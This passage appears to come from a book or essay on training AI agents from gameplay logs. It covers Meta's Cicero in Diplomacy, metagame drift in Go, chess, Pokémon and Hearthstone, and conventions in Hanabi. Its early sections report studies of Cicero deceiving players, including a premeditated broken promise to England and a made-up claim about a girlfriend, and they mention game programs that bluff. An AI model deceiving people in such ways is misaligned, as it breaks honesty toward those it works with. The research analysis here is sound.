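The researchers therefore labeled each message in the log with an "intent", meaning the moves that its sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended there. A language model can learn from these labeled messages to write messages that fit a given set of moves. During play, a planner chooses the moves, using the KL penalty that keeps Diplodocus close to human play, and the language model writes messages that fit them.

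Attaching the intents was difficult because players lied. The obvious method, using the moves they actually made, would train a model on examples such as England promising to support France and then attacking. The model would learn to promise support when planning an attack.

To avoid this, the researchers trained a separate model to predict moves from conversation, and left out the turns that looked most dishonest. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in the paper's supplement how they found these turns. They wrote a set of accusations, such as "you lied to me last turn", and used a dialogue model to estimate how likely each player was to send one at the start of the next turn. The lie score of a turn is

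L = max over players i and j of Σ P(i sends m to j | next position, this turn's conversation)

where the sum runs over the accusations m. The researchers dropped the 5 percent of turns with the highest scores. (They chose this cutoff, so it is not an estimate of how often people lie.)

They then used the resulting model to label every message in the log with an intent. Before each prediction, they added invented lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders, so that the model would treat the conversation as an agreement. England's false promise should therefore get the intent "support France", as if England had meant it. On a small test set, the predicted moves matched the content of the message 97 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a simpler method.

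The lies therefore stayed in the data, and the language model learned from their wording, but the researchers changed the plan attached to each lie. This is a clever way to get an honest agent from dishonest demonstrations, though the preference for honesty came from the researchers rather than the data.

Cicero also checked its messages before sending them, because its designers wanted it to keep secrets without lying. One filter looked for messages that contradicted its planned moves. In a test with only 20 such contradictions, it caught 65 percent. Another filter estimated how each message would affect Cicero's prospects and, in sensitive situations, discarded the worst three of eight candidates. This helped Cicero avoid telling players that it was about to attack them.

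Brown and colleagues filtered Diplomacy messages by blocking a list of offensive words, to which they added insults they found in the log or got the model to produce. Ordinary filters for abusive language would not have worked, because "Let's attack France" is a normal thing to write in the game. Their filters stopped 3 of about 1,300 sampled messages.

The conversations also contained private information. webDiplomacy removed players' identities and automatically redacted personal details before handing over the data. The automatic method missed nothing when checked against 100 games that people had redacted by hand. Brown and colleagues write that only they could use the messages and that they would not release them publicly. But Meta's announcement invited other researchers to apply for access.

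Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. The researchers told the other players about Cicero only afterwards, partly because some players in an earlier experiment without dialogue had tried to work out which player was the program in order to attack it.

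### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a stronger claim by Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, that the team designed it to "never intentionally backstab" and that its messages matched its plans when it sent them. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on the project, says that Cicero had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data". Goff adds that it played better when it didn't lie, and that the best human players learn this too.

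Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the transcripts and concluded in *AI Deception* that these claims were false. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the plan with Germany before it made the promise to England.

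Cicero's design suggests how this could happen. The planner chose orders only for the current turn, while a model that imitates people supplied the intended moves for later turns. A promise to help if someone invades might not correspond to any current order, so Cicero could make it without the planner having evaluated whether to keep it. Cicero also replanned whenever it sent or received a message, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and break it a few minutes later. That would fit Lewis's statement about current plans, but Cicero would still have broken its promise to England.

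Imitation can also lead a program to make false statements about itself. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Something like this was probably true when a person wrote it in the original log, but it was false when Cicero copied it. Cicero's designers knew about the problem and blocked around 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", that tended to introduce invented personal details, but this reply still got through.

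These examples refute the claim that Cicero never deceived anyone, but they don't show how often it did so, or whether it was worse than the people it played.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in 24 new games. Each had two to four human players, with copies of Cicero in the other seats. The researchers paid the players at least $70 a game and told them they would face a computer. Players marked their own lies and the messages they suspected. They also entered their planned moves before negotiating, so the researchers could see when a conversation had changed someone's mind. A program compared the moves players discussed with the moves they made.

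| Measure | Human to human | Human to Cicero | Cicero to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the sender marked as lies | 2.0% | 5.3% | Not applicable |
| Messages the recipient suspected | 7.1% | Not applicable | 14.4% |
| Messages followed by a broken commitment | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.76% |
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 21.1% | 8.6% | 10.9% |

(The first row differs from the percentages in the paper, 0.6 and 3.7, which divide both kinds of lie by all the messages people sent. People sent most of their messages to Cicero, so dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives a fairer comparison.)

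People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, yet it seems to have broken fewer commitments per message. Suspicion was a very poor guide to lying. Senders marked 45 of the messages between people as lies, while recipients suspected 162 and were right about five. The measure of broken commitments is also rough, because only about half of the cases flagged by the program used to detect them were real, and the program missed promises that didn't mention particular moves. The measure provides no evidence that Cicero was less reliable than people, but it couldn't have detected a false offer of friendship.

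Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy rather than communication. It won 20 of the 24 games even though it persuaded people only about half as often as they persuaded one another. When copies of Cicero played each other, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centers, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of a middling country added 2.8. The league result is therefore weak evidence of how well Cicero negotiates.

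Another possible explanation for the persuasion figures is that players rejected Cicero's proposals because they came from a program. The players knew they were facing one and became good at spotting it. They also lied to Cicero more than twice as often as they lied to people. A log of people playing together may therefore be a poor guide to how they will treat an AI agent.

### Does a lie in Diplomacy matter?

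A commenter on *On the Diplomacy AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that lying of this kind is so far from real life that it hardly counts as deception. The commenter compares it to a computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization attacking after signing a peace treaty. Park and colleagues disagree, arguing that Cicero shows AI systems can learn to deceive even when their developers try to make them honest.

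Transcripts of Cicero's Diplomacy games alone don't show that its behavior would carry over to other settings. The players accepted the possibility of betrayal by joining the game, and Cicero could do nothing except play Diplomacy. For the same reasons, the promises it kept are as weak as the ones it broke as evidence of how honest it would be elsewhere.

Goff's explanation makes this problem worse, because it treats honesty as a way of winning. Programs trained to win have learned to deceive in games where deception helps them win. Park and colleagues mention Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed people into folding, and AlphaStar, which sent troops in one direction in StarCraft II to distract from an attack elsewhere. Hiding one's cards is part of poker, so nobody would want Pluribus to reveal its own. A developer who wants an agent to be honest outside a game needs a reason for honesty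 that doesn't depend on what the game rewards.

### Behavior that seems to carry over

The clearest evidence that behaviour in a game maps onto behaviour outside it comes from navigation. In Sea Hero Quest, players study a map and then steer a boat past a series of checkpoints. *Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app is predictive of real-world wayfinding navigation performance* (Coutrot and colleagues, 2019) had 49 people aged 18 to 35 play parts of the game and then do similar tasks on foot, first in London and then, with other participants, in Paris. In both cities, people who navigated well in the game also tended to navigate well in the streets. The result held after accounting for experience with video games, and harder levels predicted street performance better than easy ones, so performance in the game didn't just reflect skill with a touchscreen.

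However, the game is better at ranking people than at measuring how far apart they are. Men did better than women in both settings, but by 0.89 standard deviations in the game and only 0.59 outside it.

Some social habits also seem to carry over. *Get out of my cyberspace!* (Jarrett, 2006) describes a study by Nick Yee and colleagues of 835 two-person interactions in Second Life, a virtual world where people meet through characters they control. Personal space and eye contact followed patterns familiar from real life. For example, pairs of male characters stood farther apart and looked at each other less than pairs of female characters did, although the researchers knew only the sex of the characters, not of the people controlling them. Since people in Second Life don't have to keep their distance and gain nothing by doing so, they probably brought the habit with them without thinking about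 it.

Moral choices are closer to what Thaw's developer wants to know. In *Mirrored Morality* (2012), Weaver and Lewis gave 75 people a questionnaire about their moral values and then recorded them playing the first act of Fallout 3, a role-playing game set after a nuclear war. Players can help the inhabitants of a town or blow the town up for money. Most participants treated the game's characters much as they would treat real people, and their questionnaire answers helped predict who would choose differently. Those who behaved badly felt guiltier but enjoyed the game just as much.

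This suggests that many people keep their values when they play. But the study compared choices in a game with answers on a questionnaire and didn't observe how anyone behaved in ordinary life. The participants also knew researchers were recording them, which may have encouraged them to be kind. And the characters in Fallout 3 are part of the program, so players weren't competing with them for territory, as they would with other players in Diplomacy.

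### When actions stop having consequences

Players also behave differently when a game gives them less reason to care about the future. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 270 million records from a test version of ArcheAge, an online role-playing game, to see what players did as the end of the test approached. All of them knew that the company would then delete their characters and possessions.

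Players stopped working toward long-term goals. They completed far fewer quests and put much less effort into improving their characters. Violence changed less. A small number of players became more likely to kill others, but there was no general outbreak.

The lack of widespread violence is mildly reassuring, but the study is weak evidence of how people would behave before a real catastrophe, because the players were going to lose only their characters and could start another game the next day. It is stronger evidence that game logs can mislead a model trained on them. Giving up on quests was sensible when the rewards were about to disappear, but a model trained to imitate players in the last week of such a test would learn that people don't plan ahead.

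Glitches raise a similar difficulty because they allow things the designers never intended. In September 2005, the designers of World of Warcraft added a contagious disease that was supposed to affect only players fighting a particular monster in a dungeon. Players discovered that their animal companions could carry it out of the dungeon, and it spread through the game's cities, where it killed weaker characters within seconds. Some players tried to heal the sick, some fled, and some infected others on purpose.

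In *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds to shed light on real world epidemics*, Lofgren and Fefferman (2007) argued that outbreaks in virtual worlds could help scientists study how people respond to disease. Players' reactions were certainly more varied than those in a simple mathematical model of an epidemic. But a dead character in World of Warcraft soon comes back to life, so the game probably exaggerates how many people would walk into an infected city out of curiosity or spread a disease as a joke. Using a glitch also differs from breaking a rule that players have accepted, because players may reasonably disagree about whether something the program allows is forbidden.

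The evidence that behavior in a game carries over to ordinary life is strongest for finding one's way and keeping a comfortable distance from others. People already do both outside games, and the rules don't change what these actions mean. For moral choices, the evidence links what players do in a story to the values they report, but not to their conduct outside the game. The rules most change the meaning of lying, stealing and killing, and none of these studies checked whether players who do these things in a game are more likely to do them elsewhere. P417's route across the island is therefore better evidence of what P417 is like than the robbery is, even though the robbery matters far more to a developer whose assistant has to deal with strangers.

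## How winning strategies change over time

The line at 20:58:40 may go out of date even for a developer who only wants to know how people play Thaw. Suppose that most players survive that March by raiding sleepers. Then some of them start to set traps, lie down beside the traps and wait for raiders. Raiding stops working, and a year later the log contains few raids, although the players may be no kinder than before.

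"Metagame" is players' term for the strategies in use at a given time and how they fare against one another. A model trained on a log of choices made under one metagame may later be used with players who have moved on to another.

### What makes a metagame change

The most visible cause is a patch, in which the developer changes the game. In the online card game Hearthstone, players build 30-card decks from more than 1,900 cards. *The Many AI Challenges of Hearthstone* (Hoover, Togelius and colleagues, 2019) describes a strong deck built around one card, which gains power if every other card in the deck has an odd cost. Blizzard, which owns the game, regularly adds cards to standard play and removes others, which shifts the metagame unpredictably every few months. If that card is removed, the log will still contain every decision people made with the deck, but players in standard play will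 no longer face those decisions.

The rules of old games also change, much as patches change video games. In the early 1950s, it became standard in the board game Go to give the second player extra points to make up for moving second. Beheim (2025) explains in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that the second player then no longer had to play so aggressively.

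Strategies also change while the rules stay the same. In *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes*, Saravanan and Guzdial (2024) describe how players keep inventing ways to beat the dominant strategy, and how some of these become dominant themselves. Players also copy one another, sometimes on very little evidence. Beheim's example is a reply in Go that became popular in the late 1980s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional play.

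The records may also cover different players over time. Prominent Chinese players disappear from Beheim's records in the 1960s, when the Cultural Revolution made Go politically unpopular. Their absence would change the mix of openings, much as the robbery rate in Thaw's log changes when players quit.

Popularity can change a game's rules. On Pokémon Showdown, a website where people battle with teams of fictional creatures, a fan community called Smogon sorts the creatures into tiers by how often players use them. If a creature is popular enough in a higher tier, Smogon bans it from all the tiers below. The creature would then disappear from the lower tiers' logs, even if the players who used it there liked it as much as ever.

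### Why the changes need not settle

The replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes how copying and competition change a population. Let x_i be the share of players using strategy i, f_i its average payoff against the current population, and f̄ the average payoff of all players. Then

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

A strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. If raiding always did better than every other strategy, its share would climb toward 100 percent and stay there.

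Rock, paper, scissors behaves differently. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. If 60 percent of players choose rock, 30 percent paper and 10 percent scissors, rock's average payoff is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. Paper's is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and scissors' is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. The average over all players is zero, because every win is someone else's loss. Paper's share therefore grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, while rock's shrinks at 0.12 and scissors' at 0.03. As paper replaces rock, scissors' average payoff becomes positive and its share recovers.

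The shares would stay constant if each were one third, but a population that starts with different shares never reaches that point. If r, p and s are the shares of rock, paper and scissors, their payoffs are s − p, r − s and p − r. These add up to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. It starts at 0.018, but equal shares would require 0.037. Instead, the shares cycle. At one point 60 percent of the population plays paper, 30 percent scissors and 10 percent rock. Later 60 percent play scissors, and eventually the original shares return.

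Thaw could have a similar loop, in which raiders rob gatherers, trappers catch raiders, and gatherers do better than trappers, who spend the evening lying still. Logs from two seasons might then show very different amounts of robbery without any patch or change in what the players want. The equation is incomplete, since real players experiment and follow fashions, while in the equation a strategy with a share of zero can never appear. But it shows that a metagame may never settle, even if researchers delay collecting data until it does.

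### Measuring drift

Suppose that raiders, trappers and gatherers make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of Thaw's players one March, and 20, 30 and 50 percent the next. The KL divergence, used earlier to keep a planner close to human play, can measure the change:

0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.59

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. The number has a direct meaning for a behavior clone. A model that learned the first year's shares perfectly has an average loss of 0.90 in that year and 1.61 in the next. Even a perfect model of the second year would have a loss of 1.03, because play has become more varied. The remaining 0.59 is the cost of being out of date. (A model that gave each strategy a probability of one third would score 1.10, so the outdated clone is now worse than one that knows nothing.)

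A model that always predicts raiding, the old favorite, is right 60 percent of the time in the first year and 20 percent in the second.

The KL divergence becomes infinite if players adopt a strategy that no one used before, as they do whenever Hearthstone gets new cards. Beheim avoids this by using the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each year's strategy shares with the average of the two years. For Thaw, this divergence is about 0.13 nats.

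Chance also produces some divergence, especially in months with few games. Beheim repeatedly drew 100 games from each period so that busy and quiet years were comparable. Thaw's developer could estimate the effect of chance by splitting one month's players in half at random and measuring how much the halves differ. Any such measure also depends on the categories used, because it misses changes within them. For example, the share of trappers stayed at 30 percent, but they may be setting quite different traps.

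### Copying in chess and Foldit

Researchers can use chess records to study what players copy. In *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) analyzed 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019 between players rated 2000 or above. They first assumed that players choose moves in proportion to how often others played them the year before. They then estimated whether moves became more or less common because they were rare, because players won with them, or because the year's top 50 players used them or won with them. The model is a year-by-year version of the replicator equation, except that a move's "fitness" includes anything that makes players choose it.

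They fitted it to three positions, using data from 1980 onward:

| Position | Games | What changed | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen's Pawn, Black's first reply | 1,083,146 | The two main replies traded popularity | Players favored whichever was rarer |
| Caro-Kann, White's third move | 80,890 | Exchanging pawns declined | Players who exchanged did badly |
| Najdorf Sicilian, White's sixth move | 82,557 | A small pawn move at the edge of the board spread | Top players won with it |

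Rarity had a modest effect, shifting the chance of a move by at most 1.9 percentage points from one year to the next. The third result is harder to interpret because ordinary players may have been copying top players or using the same software. Lappo and colleagues attribute it to prestige, but they also note that chess programs introduced this kind of pawn move and that top players often have teams studying such programs.

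Some parts of the game also changed much more than others. The popularity of different first moves hardly changed in almost 50 years, while some replies in the Najdorf became obsolete. A single rate of change for chess would therefore be a poor guide to which parts of a log are still usable.

In Foldit, an online game in which players fold models of proteins, the record of copying is even clearer. Khatib, Cooper and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*, gave players tools to write their strategies as small programs, called recipes, which others could run and modify. According to *Games with a scientific purpose*, 568 players wrote 5,202 recipes in three and a half months and ran them more than 150,000 times. Players used one recipe, Blue Fuse, over three times as often as any other.

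A player known as Vertex wrote Blue Fuse, partly borrowing from someone else's recipe, Acid Tweeker. "Blue Fuse spawned from Acid Tweeker," Vertex wrote in an email quoted in the University of Washington's *Paper uncovers power of Foldit gamers strategies* (2011), adding that it now had "many children of its own".

Blue Fuse closely resembled an algorithm that scientists had developed but not yet published. Two groups arriving at the same method is decent evidence that it works. Popularity is much weaker evidence, because many of the 150,000 runs repeat one person's idea. Players still had to decide when to use a recipe, and even Blue Fuse gave no advantage at the wrong stage of a puzzle. A model trained on Foldit's log might learn more about human judgment from when players ran a recipe than from the folding steps inside it.

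### Training on ten years of Pokémon battles

For *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected more than 475,000 Pokémon Showdown battles, dating back to 2014, as training data. They concentrated on the four oldest versions of the game, where the rules are mostly settled but players still change their teams and tactics.

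The records show each battle as a spectator saw it, so parts of both teams may never appear. The researchers filled the gaps using statistics from all available years on which teams people build, and chose to ignore how those teams change over time. A battle from 2015 may therefore contain guesses based on how people built teams in 2023, and sorting the battles by date afterwards can't correct these errors.

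Training on the whole log also assumes that past players and teams resemble current ones. "This is false, but it may be close enough," the researchers write. The main log ended in September 2024, and the agents played people on the website from late December to March. The largest agent trained only on human battles, with extra weight on choices that seemed to help win, had a 41 to 58 percent chance of beating a random opponent, depending on the version of the game. So including ten-year-old battles didn't ruin the agent. But the researchers did not compare it with one trained only on recent battles, so it is unclear how much the older ones hurt its play.

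The researchers improved the agents by adding battles that the agents played against each other. Most of these battles used deliberately odd teams, so that the agents would not learn them as examples of how people play. Adding these battles raised the agents' chance of winning to between 64 and 80 percent. When the researchers instead let an agent practice against versions of itself with realistic teams, it became much better at beating its earlier self but improved only inconsistently against people. It appeared to play against people as if they were copies of itself.

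An agent's measured performance can also change when its opponents do. In the oldest version of the game, the best agent's estimated chance of beating a random opponent reached 79.9 percent, then fell over its next 100 battles. The agent was the same, but a tournament had required top players to open new accounts, so some very strong opponents had low ratings.

*VGC-Bench* (2025) covers the official Pokémon championship format. It provides data from human play for training and tests whether agents can cope with many different teams, which even experts find hard. This is a sensible test for a game where new teams keep appearing, but it covers only part of how play changes over time, because players also find new ways to use old teams.

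### Go after AlphaGo

Players change their strategies by learning from one another, and in Go they have also learned from machines. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and players could soon study with similar programs at home.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, the superhuman program KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations, and the researchers compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. Move quality was fairly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from previously recorded games earlier in the game. These players were professionals, but recreational players study with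 the same programs.

Memorizing the machine's moves could explain some of this improvement, but probably not all of it. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that point 99 percent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also responded better right after an opponent departed from the machine's recommended moves, when a memorized line would no longer help.

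New moves improved the most. Before the programs arrived, a game's first new move scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than a comparable familiar move. Afterwards it scored only about 0.09 points lower, and novelty alone still didn't make a move better than average.

The programs probably caused the improvement, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, reports a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

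Beheim's longer history seems to suggest the opposite, but players could still have kept what they learned from the machines. In 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, the divergence between one year's opening moves and the next year's spiked in 2018 and then returned to its earlier level. Beheim calls the disruption modest, and the main families of openings survived. But the measure compares neighboring years, so a low value in 2024 means only that openings had stopped changing quickly. The study also looks mainly at the first two moves, while Shin and colleagues looked at the first 60, which leave far more room to improve.

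Beheim removed the 828 games that included any of 51 AI players. Removing what people learned from AI is much harder. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites research showing that human players have chosen the same moves as an AlphaGo-like program much more often since 2017. This agreement had already been growing for three centuries, so some of it probably comes from people and machines finding the same good moves separately. No one can tell from the record whether a player learned a particular post-2017 move from AI or found it independently.

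### Unlabeled opponents in PUBG

AI can also change gameplay logs by playing in matches. PUBG: Battlegrounds is an online shooter in which dozens of players fight to be the last one alive. In 2020 its developers added computer-controlled opponents to some matches because beginners kept losing to veterans and leaving. During a match, players usually couldn't tell which opponents were bots.

In *Interlopers or Catalysts?* (2026), Yang, Wang and Qiu followed 3,798 players for 36 weeks and compared those who met bots with those who played only in all-human matches. Players who met bots spent 49.3 percent more time playing and 27.7 percent more time playing with friends, according to George Mason University's summary, *Fake it until they make it* (2026). The researchers think beating bots made players more confident and more willing to join a team.

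The direction of the effect was the same in many checks, but its size is uncertain. According to the study's online appendices, percentages from this kind of model are unreliable when many values are zero, and people seem to have played in only about 37 percent of the weeks counted. The estimated increase in the number of matches is 16.7 percent with the main model and 78 percent with a model better suited to zeros. Controlling for COVID-19 cases instead of for each week nearly halves the estimated effect on play time.

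The comparison is also hard to interpret because players can only meet their first bot in a week when they play. The share of matches played with friends jumped by 34 percentage points in the week of the first encounter, then stayed 8 to 11 points above its earlier level. The smaller, lasting increase is more plausibly an effect of the bots. Even that increase may partly reflect who chose all-human matches. According to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends*, players who want more authentic competition can select modes without bots.

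Bots change who appears in PUBG's log. If they keep beginners from quitting, they reduce one kind of survivorship bias, but the logs from before and after 2020 then describe different groups of people. Bots also change how people play. One player told the researchers that matches with bots were a chance to try out weapons and tactics without pressure. The match records identify the bots, so a developer can delete the bots' actions, but the remaining human actions are still responses to opponents that were easier to beat than most people.

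### When the log stops being independent

Suppose a developer finds that an AI agent makes the same choice as human players half the time. The agent then becomes popular, and 30 percent of players start copying it exactly. If the others play as before, agreement rises to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65 percent, even though the agent hasn't changed. The newer gameplay data can no longer serve as a separate check on the agent, because some of it comes from players who copy the agent.

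Unlabeled bots cause a related problem. Thaw's owner might fill quiet servers with clones trained on data from that first March, when 60 percent of players were raiders. If only 20 percent of people raid a year later, but clones make up 40 percent of the characters and still raid at the old rate, 36 percent of the characters in the log will be raiders. A new clone trained on that log would raid more than people do by then, and its games would go into the next log. Grigsby and colleagues' agents already add battles to the public records that later agents may learn from.

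A developer who wants to predict how people play Go today should use today's games, which reflect what players have learned from AI. These games are less useful, however many there are, as evidence of what people would do without AI or as an independent standard for judging an AI.

### Version tags, date splits and recent play

The simplest remedy is to tag each line of the log with the version of the game. A model can then take the version as an input, as Maia-2 does with players' ratings, or a developer can discard data from versions with different rules. This keeps a model from learning to use a card that no longer exists. But the tag doesn't capture what players discover between patches, and it divides the log into small pieces, which in Hearthstone cover only a few months each. On the day of a patch, there is no data yet for the new version.

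Simulation may fill some of that gap. Saravanan and Guzdial had programs play Pokémon under changed rules to predict which creatures would become popular, and report high accuracy on past changes. They aimed for programs that play about as well as an average person, since average players largely determine what is popular. But their programs play to win, so a similar simulation of Thaw might predict that raiding will stop being an effective strategy without predicting how many people will keep raiding for fun.

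Splitting by date means training a model on earlier play and testing it on later play. Many developers would instead set aside a random sample of games for testing, which hides drift. If Thaw's log covers both Marches equally, raiders make up 40 percent of it. A model that always predicts raiding will be right 40 percent of the time on a random sample, but only 20 percent of the time on future games if the second year's pattern continues. A date split reveals this problem. However, it leaves the newest and most relevant games out of training, and the result describes only one stretch of time, so a model that did well over a quiet winter may do badly after the next patch.

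The third option is to keep the whole log but give recent play more weight. A line that is a months old might get the weight

w = 2^(−a/h)

so that its influence halves every h months. With a half-life of three months and equal amounts of play each month, a ten-year log gives estimates about as precise as 8.7 months of unweighted data. Rare situations suffer most, because the log may contain only a few examples of them from any one year.

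Weighting recent games more heavily also assumes that the recent past is the best guide to the future. This assumption fails when old strategies return. In the rock, paper, scissors loop, a model trained with little weight on games where players chose rock will perform poorly when rock returns. Beheim found an opening in Go that disappeared during Japan's Edo period and reappeared in the late 20th century, followed by different moves. Old games would have helped a model recognize the opening, but not predict the new moves that followed it.

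In many games, AI has influenced recent play the most, so giving recent play more weight makes a model more current but less independent of AI. For example, records of professional Go from before players could learn from superhuman programs are more than ten years old, and the players were measurably weaker than today's professionals.

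## How players' conventions and rules of conduct change

A Go player who gives up a weak opening benefits even if nobody else does the same, but other habits in a game log work only because people share them. Suppose players in Thaw start dropping a lit torch when they meet a stranger, to show that they haven't come to steal. Dropping a hat would work just as well if everyone understood the signal. Dropping the torch is a convention, a shared way of acting that works because people expect others to follow it.

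Suppose the players also come to despise anyone who robs a beginner, and refuse to trade with people who do. They now have a norm, a rule of conduct that people uphold by approving of those who follow it and punishing those who don't. A norm can survive even when people would gain by breaking it, as they would here, because beginners are the easiest players to rob.

Players tend to drop a strategy when it stops winning, a convention when they expect others to drop it, and a norm when they no longer mind if people break it. Norm drift is change over time in what a community expects, approves or punishes.

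A log usually records such a change without the reason for it. If robberies fall by half in a year, raiders may have lost too much to traps, the torches may have prevented fights, or players may have begun to shun thieves. A developer could check whether players still rob sleepers when it is safe and profitable. If they don't, traps can't be the whole explanation. If players have also stopped trading with known thieves, a norm is the more likely cause.

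### How strangers settle on a name

A convention can form without anyone planning it. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited people online for a naming game. In each round, two players saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it without seeing the other's choice. Both earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, although nobody could go into debt. The players then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to another partner. They didn't know how many people were in the group, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

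If a share q of a player's possible partners use a certain name, typing it earns on average

0.50q − 0.25(1 − q) = 0.75q − 0.25 dollars

If we ignore the rule about debt, the only thing about a name that affects the payment is the share of partners who use it. A name used by a third of partners breaks even, and a name that everyone uses earns the full 50 cents.

When anyone in the group could meet anyone else, players always settled on one name. In groups of 24, more than 60 percent of players were using it by round 12, and everyone was by round 22. The same thing happened in groups of 48 and in one group of 96. In other groups, each player could meet only the same four people. Neighbors soon agreed on a name, but different parts of the group kept using different names, and on average only a third of players used the most popular one.

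Players of online games often stick to one server or one circle of friends, so a gameplay log may contain several conventions, each of which works within its own group. If three names for the same thing are equally common and a model trained to imitate the players picks among them at random, it will match its partner only a third of the time. It would do better if it had information about which group the partner came from.

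### How a minority can change the name

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of game to study how a convention ends. They divided 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30 and let each group settle on a name. They then added confederates who always typed an alternative name. Players could not tell whether a partner was a confederate (*Tipping Point Supplementary Materials*, 2018).

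Confederates failed to spread the new name in groups where they made up 21 percent or less. By the last round, an average of only 6 percent of the other players in those groups were using it. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, most of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, the name failed to spread in one but spread in the other, which had one more confederate.

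The researchers' model shows how a minority can change the name a group uses. Each player remembers about a dozen recent partners and types the name that was more common among them. If confederates make up 20 percent of the group, about 1 percent of the other players will by chance have met enough of them to switch. This raises the new name's share to about 21 percent, where it stays. If confederates make up 25 percent, about 3 percent of the others switch at first, which raises the share to nearly 28 percent. More players then see the new name often enough to switch, and eventually it takes over.

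Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 percent threshold is not universal. In their model, it rises if people have longer memories or favor the established name. The players in their experiment also had no reason to care what the face was called, whereas people may resist giving up a rule they think is right. The experiment is therefore better evidence about conventions like Thaw's torches than about Thaw players' views on robbing beginners.

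### What a hint means in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game whose online players have written down many of their conventions. The team builds five stacks, one in each color, from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out every card of one color or number in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card returns one token. After three wrong plays, the game ends and the team scores zero.

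There are too few hints to describe every card, so good teams agree that a hint means more than its literal content. The best-documented system belongs to the H-Group, an online community founded in 2016. Its players add new cards on the left, so the oldest are on the right. In H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, the "chop" is the oldest card that has received no hint, and players discard it when they have nothing better to do. A hint that includes the chop is about that card and means either "keep this" or "play this". The card's owner works out which from the cards in view. A hint that doesn't include the chop normally means "play the leftmost card this hint has newly marked".

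*Turbo v2*, a system for two players, gives the same hints different meanings. Take a player with five cards, none of which has received a hint:

| Hint | Usual H-Group meaning | Usual Turbo meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Red", marking only the middle card | Play the middle card | Play the card to its left |
| "Five", marking only the oldest card | Keep the oldest card | Discard the card to its left |

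An H-Group player who tries to save a 5 could therefore make a Turbo player discard the card beside it, even though both followed their own rules. In another system, described in *List of other conventions sets used online*, the color of a hint gives a position in the hand, so "red" means "play your leftmost card" wherever the red cards are.

Someone who doesn't know the conventions can easily misread the log. The H-Group allows bluffs, in which a hint falsely suggests that the next player holds a particular card, to get that player to play a different but useful one. Playing the card immediately reveals the bluff. A developer who labeled this as deception would be confusing it with the lies people tell in Diplomacy, which benefit only the liar.

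### How players write and revise their systems

Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, describes learning the H-Group's system from 2020. Chen's friends had played with a few loose ideas, such as that a hint means "play all of these", and rarely got a perfect score. Chen found that with even the H-Group's basic conventions, a team that makes few mistakes can get a perfect score more often than not. This is one player's estimate, but it suggests why people make the effort to learn the conventions. In *The Beginner's Guide*, the H-Group asks newcomers to study for an hour before joining a game.

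H-Group's system of conventions had 25 levels when Chen wrote. According to the group's *About*, it began documenting its conventions properly as the list grew. Its members reviewed their games move by move, discussing hard decisions and mistakes. They also learned to break the conventions when a game required it. The written rules are therefore a better guide to what players expect of one another than to every move in the log.

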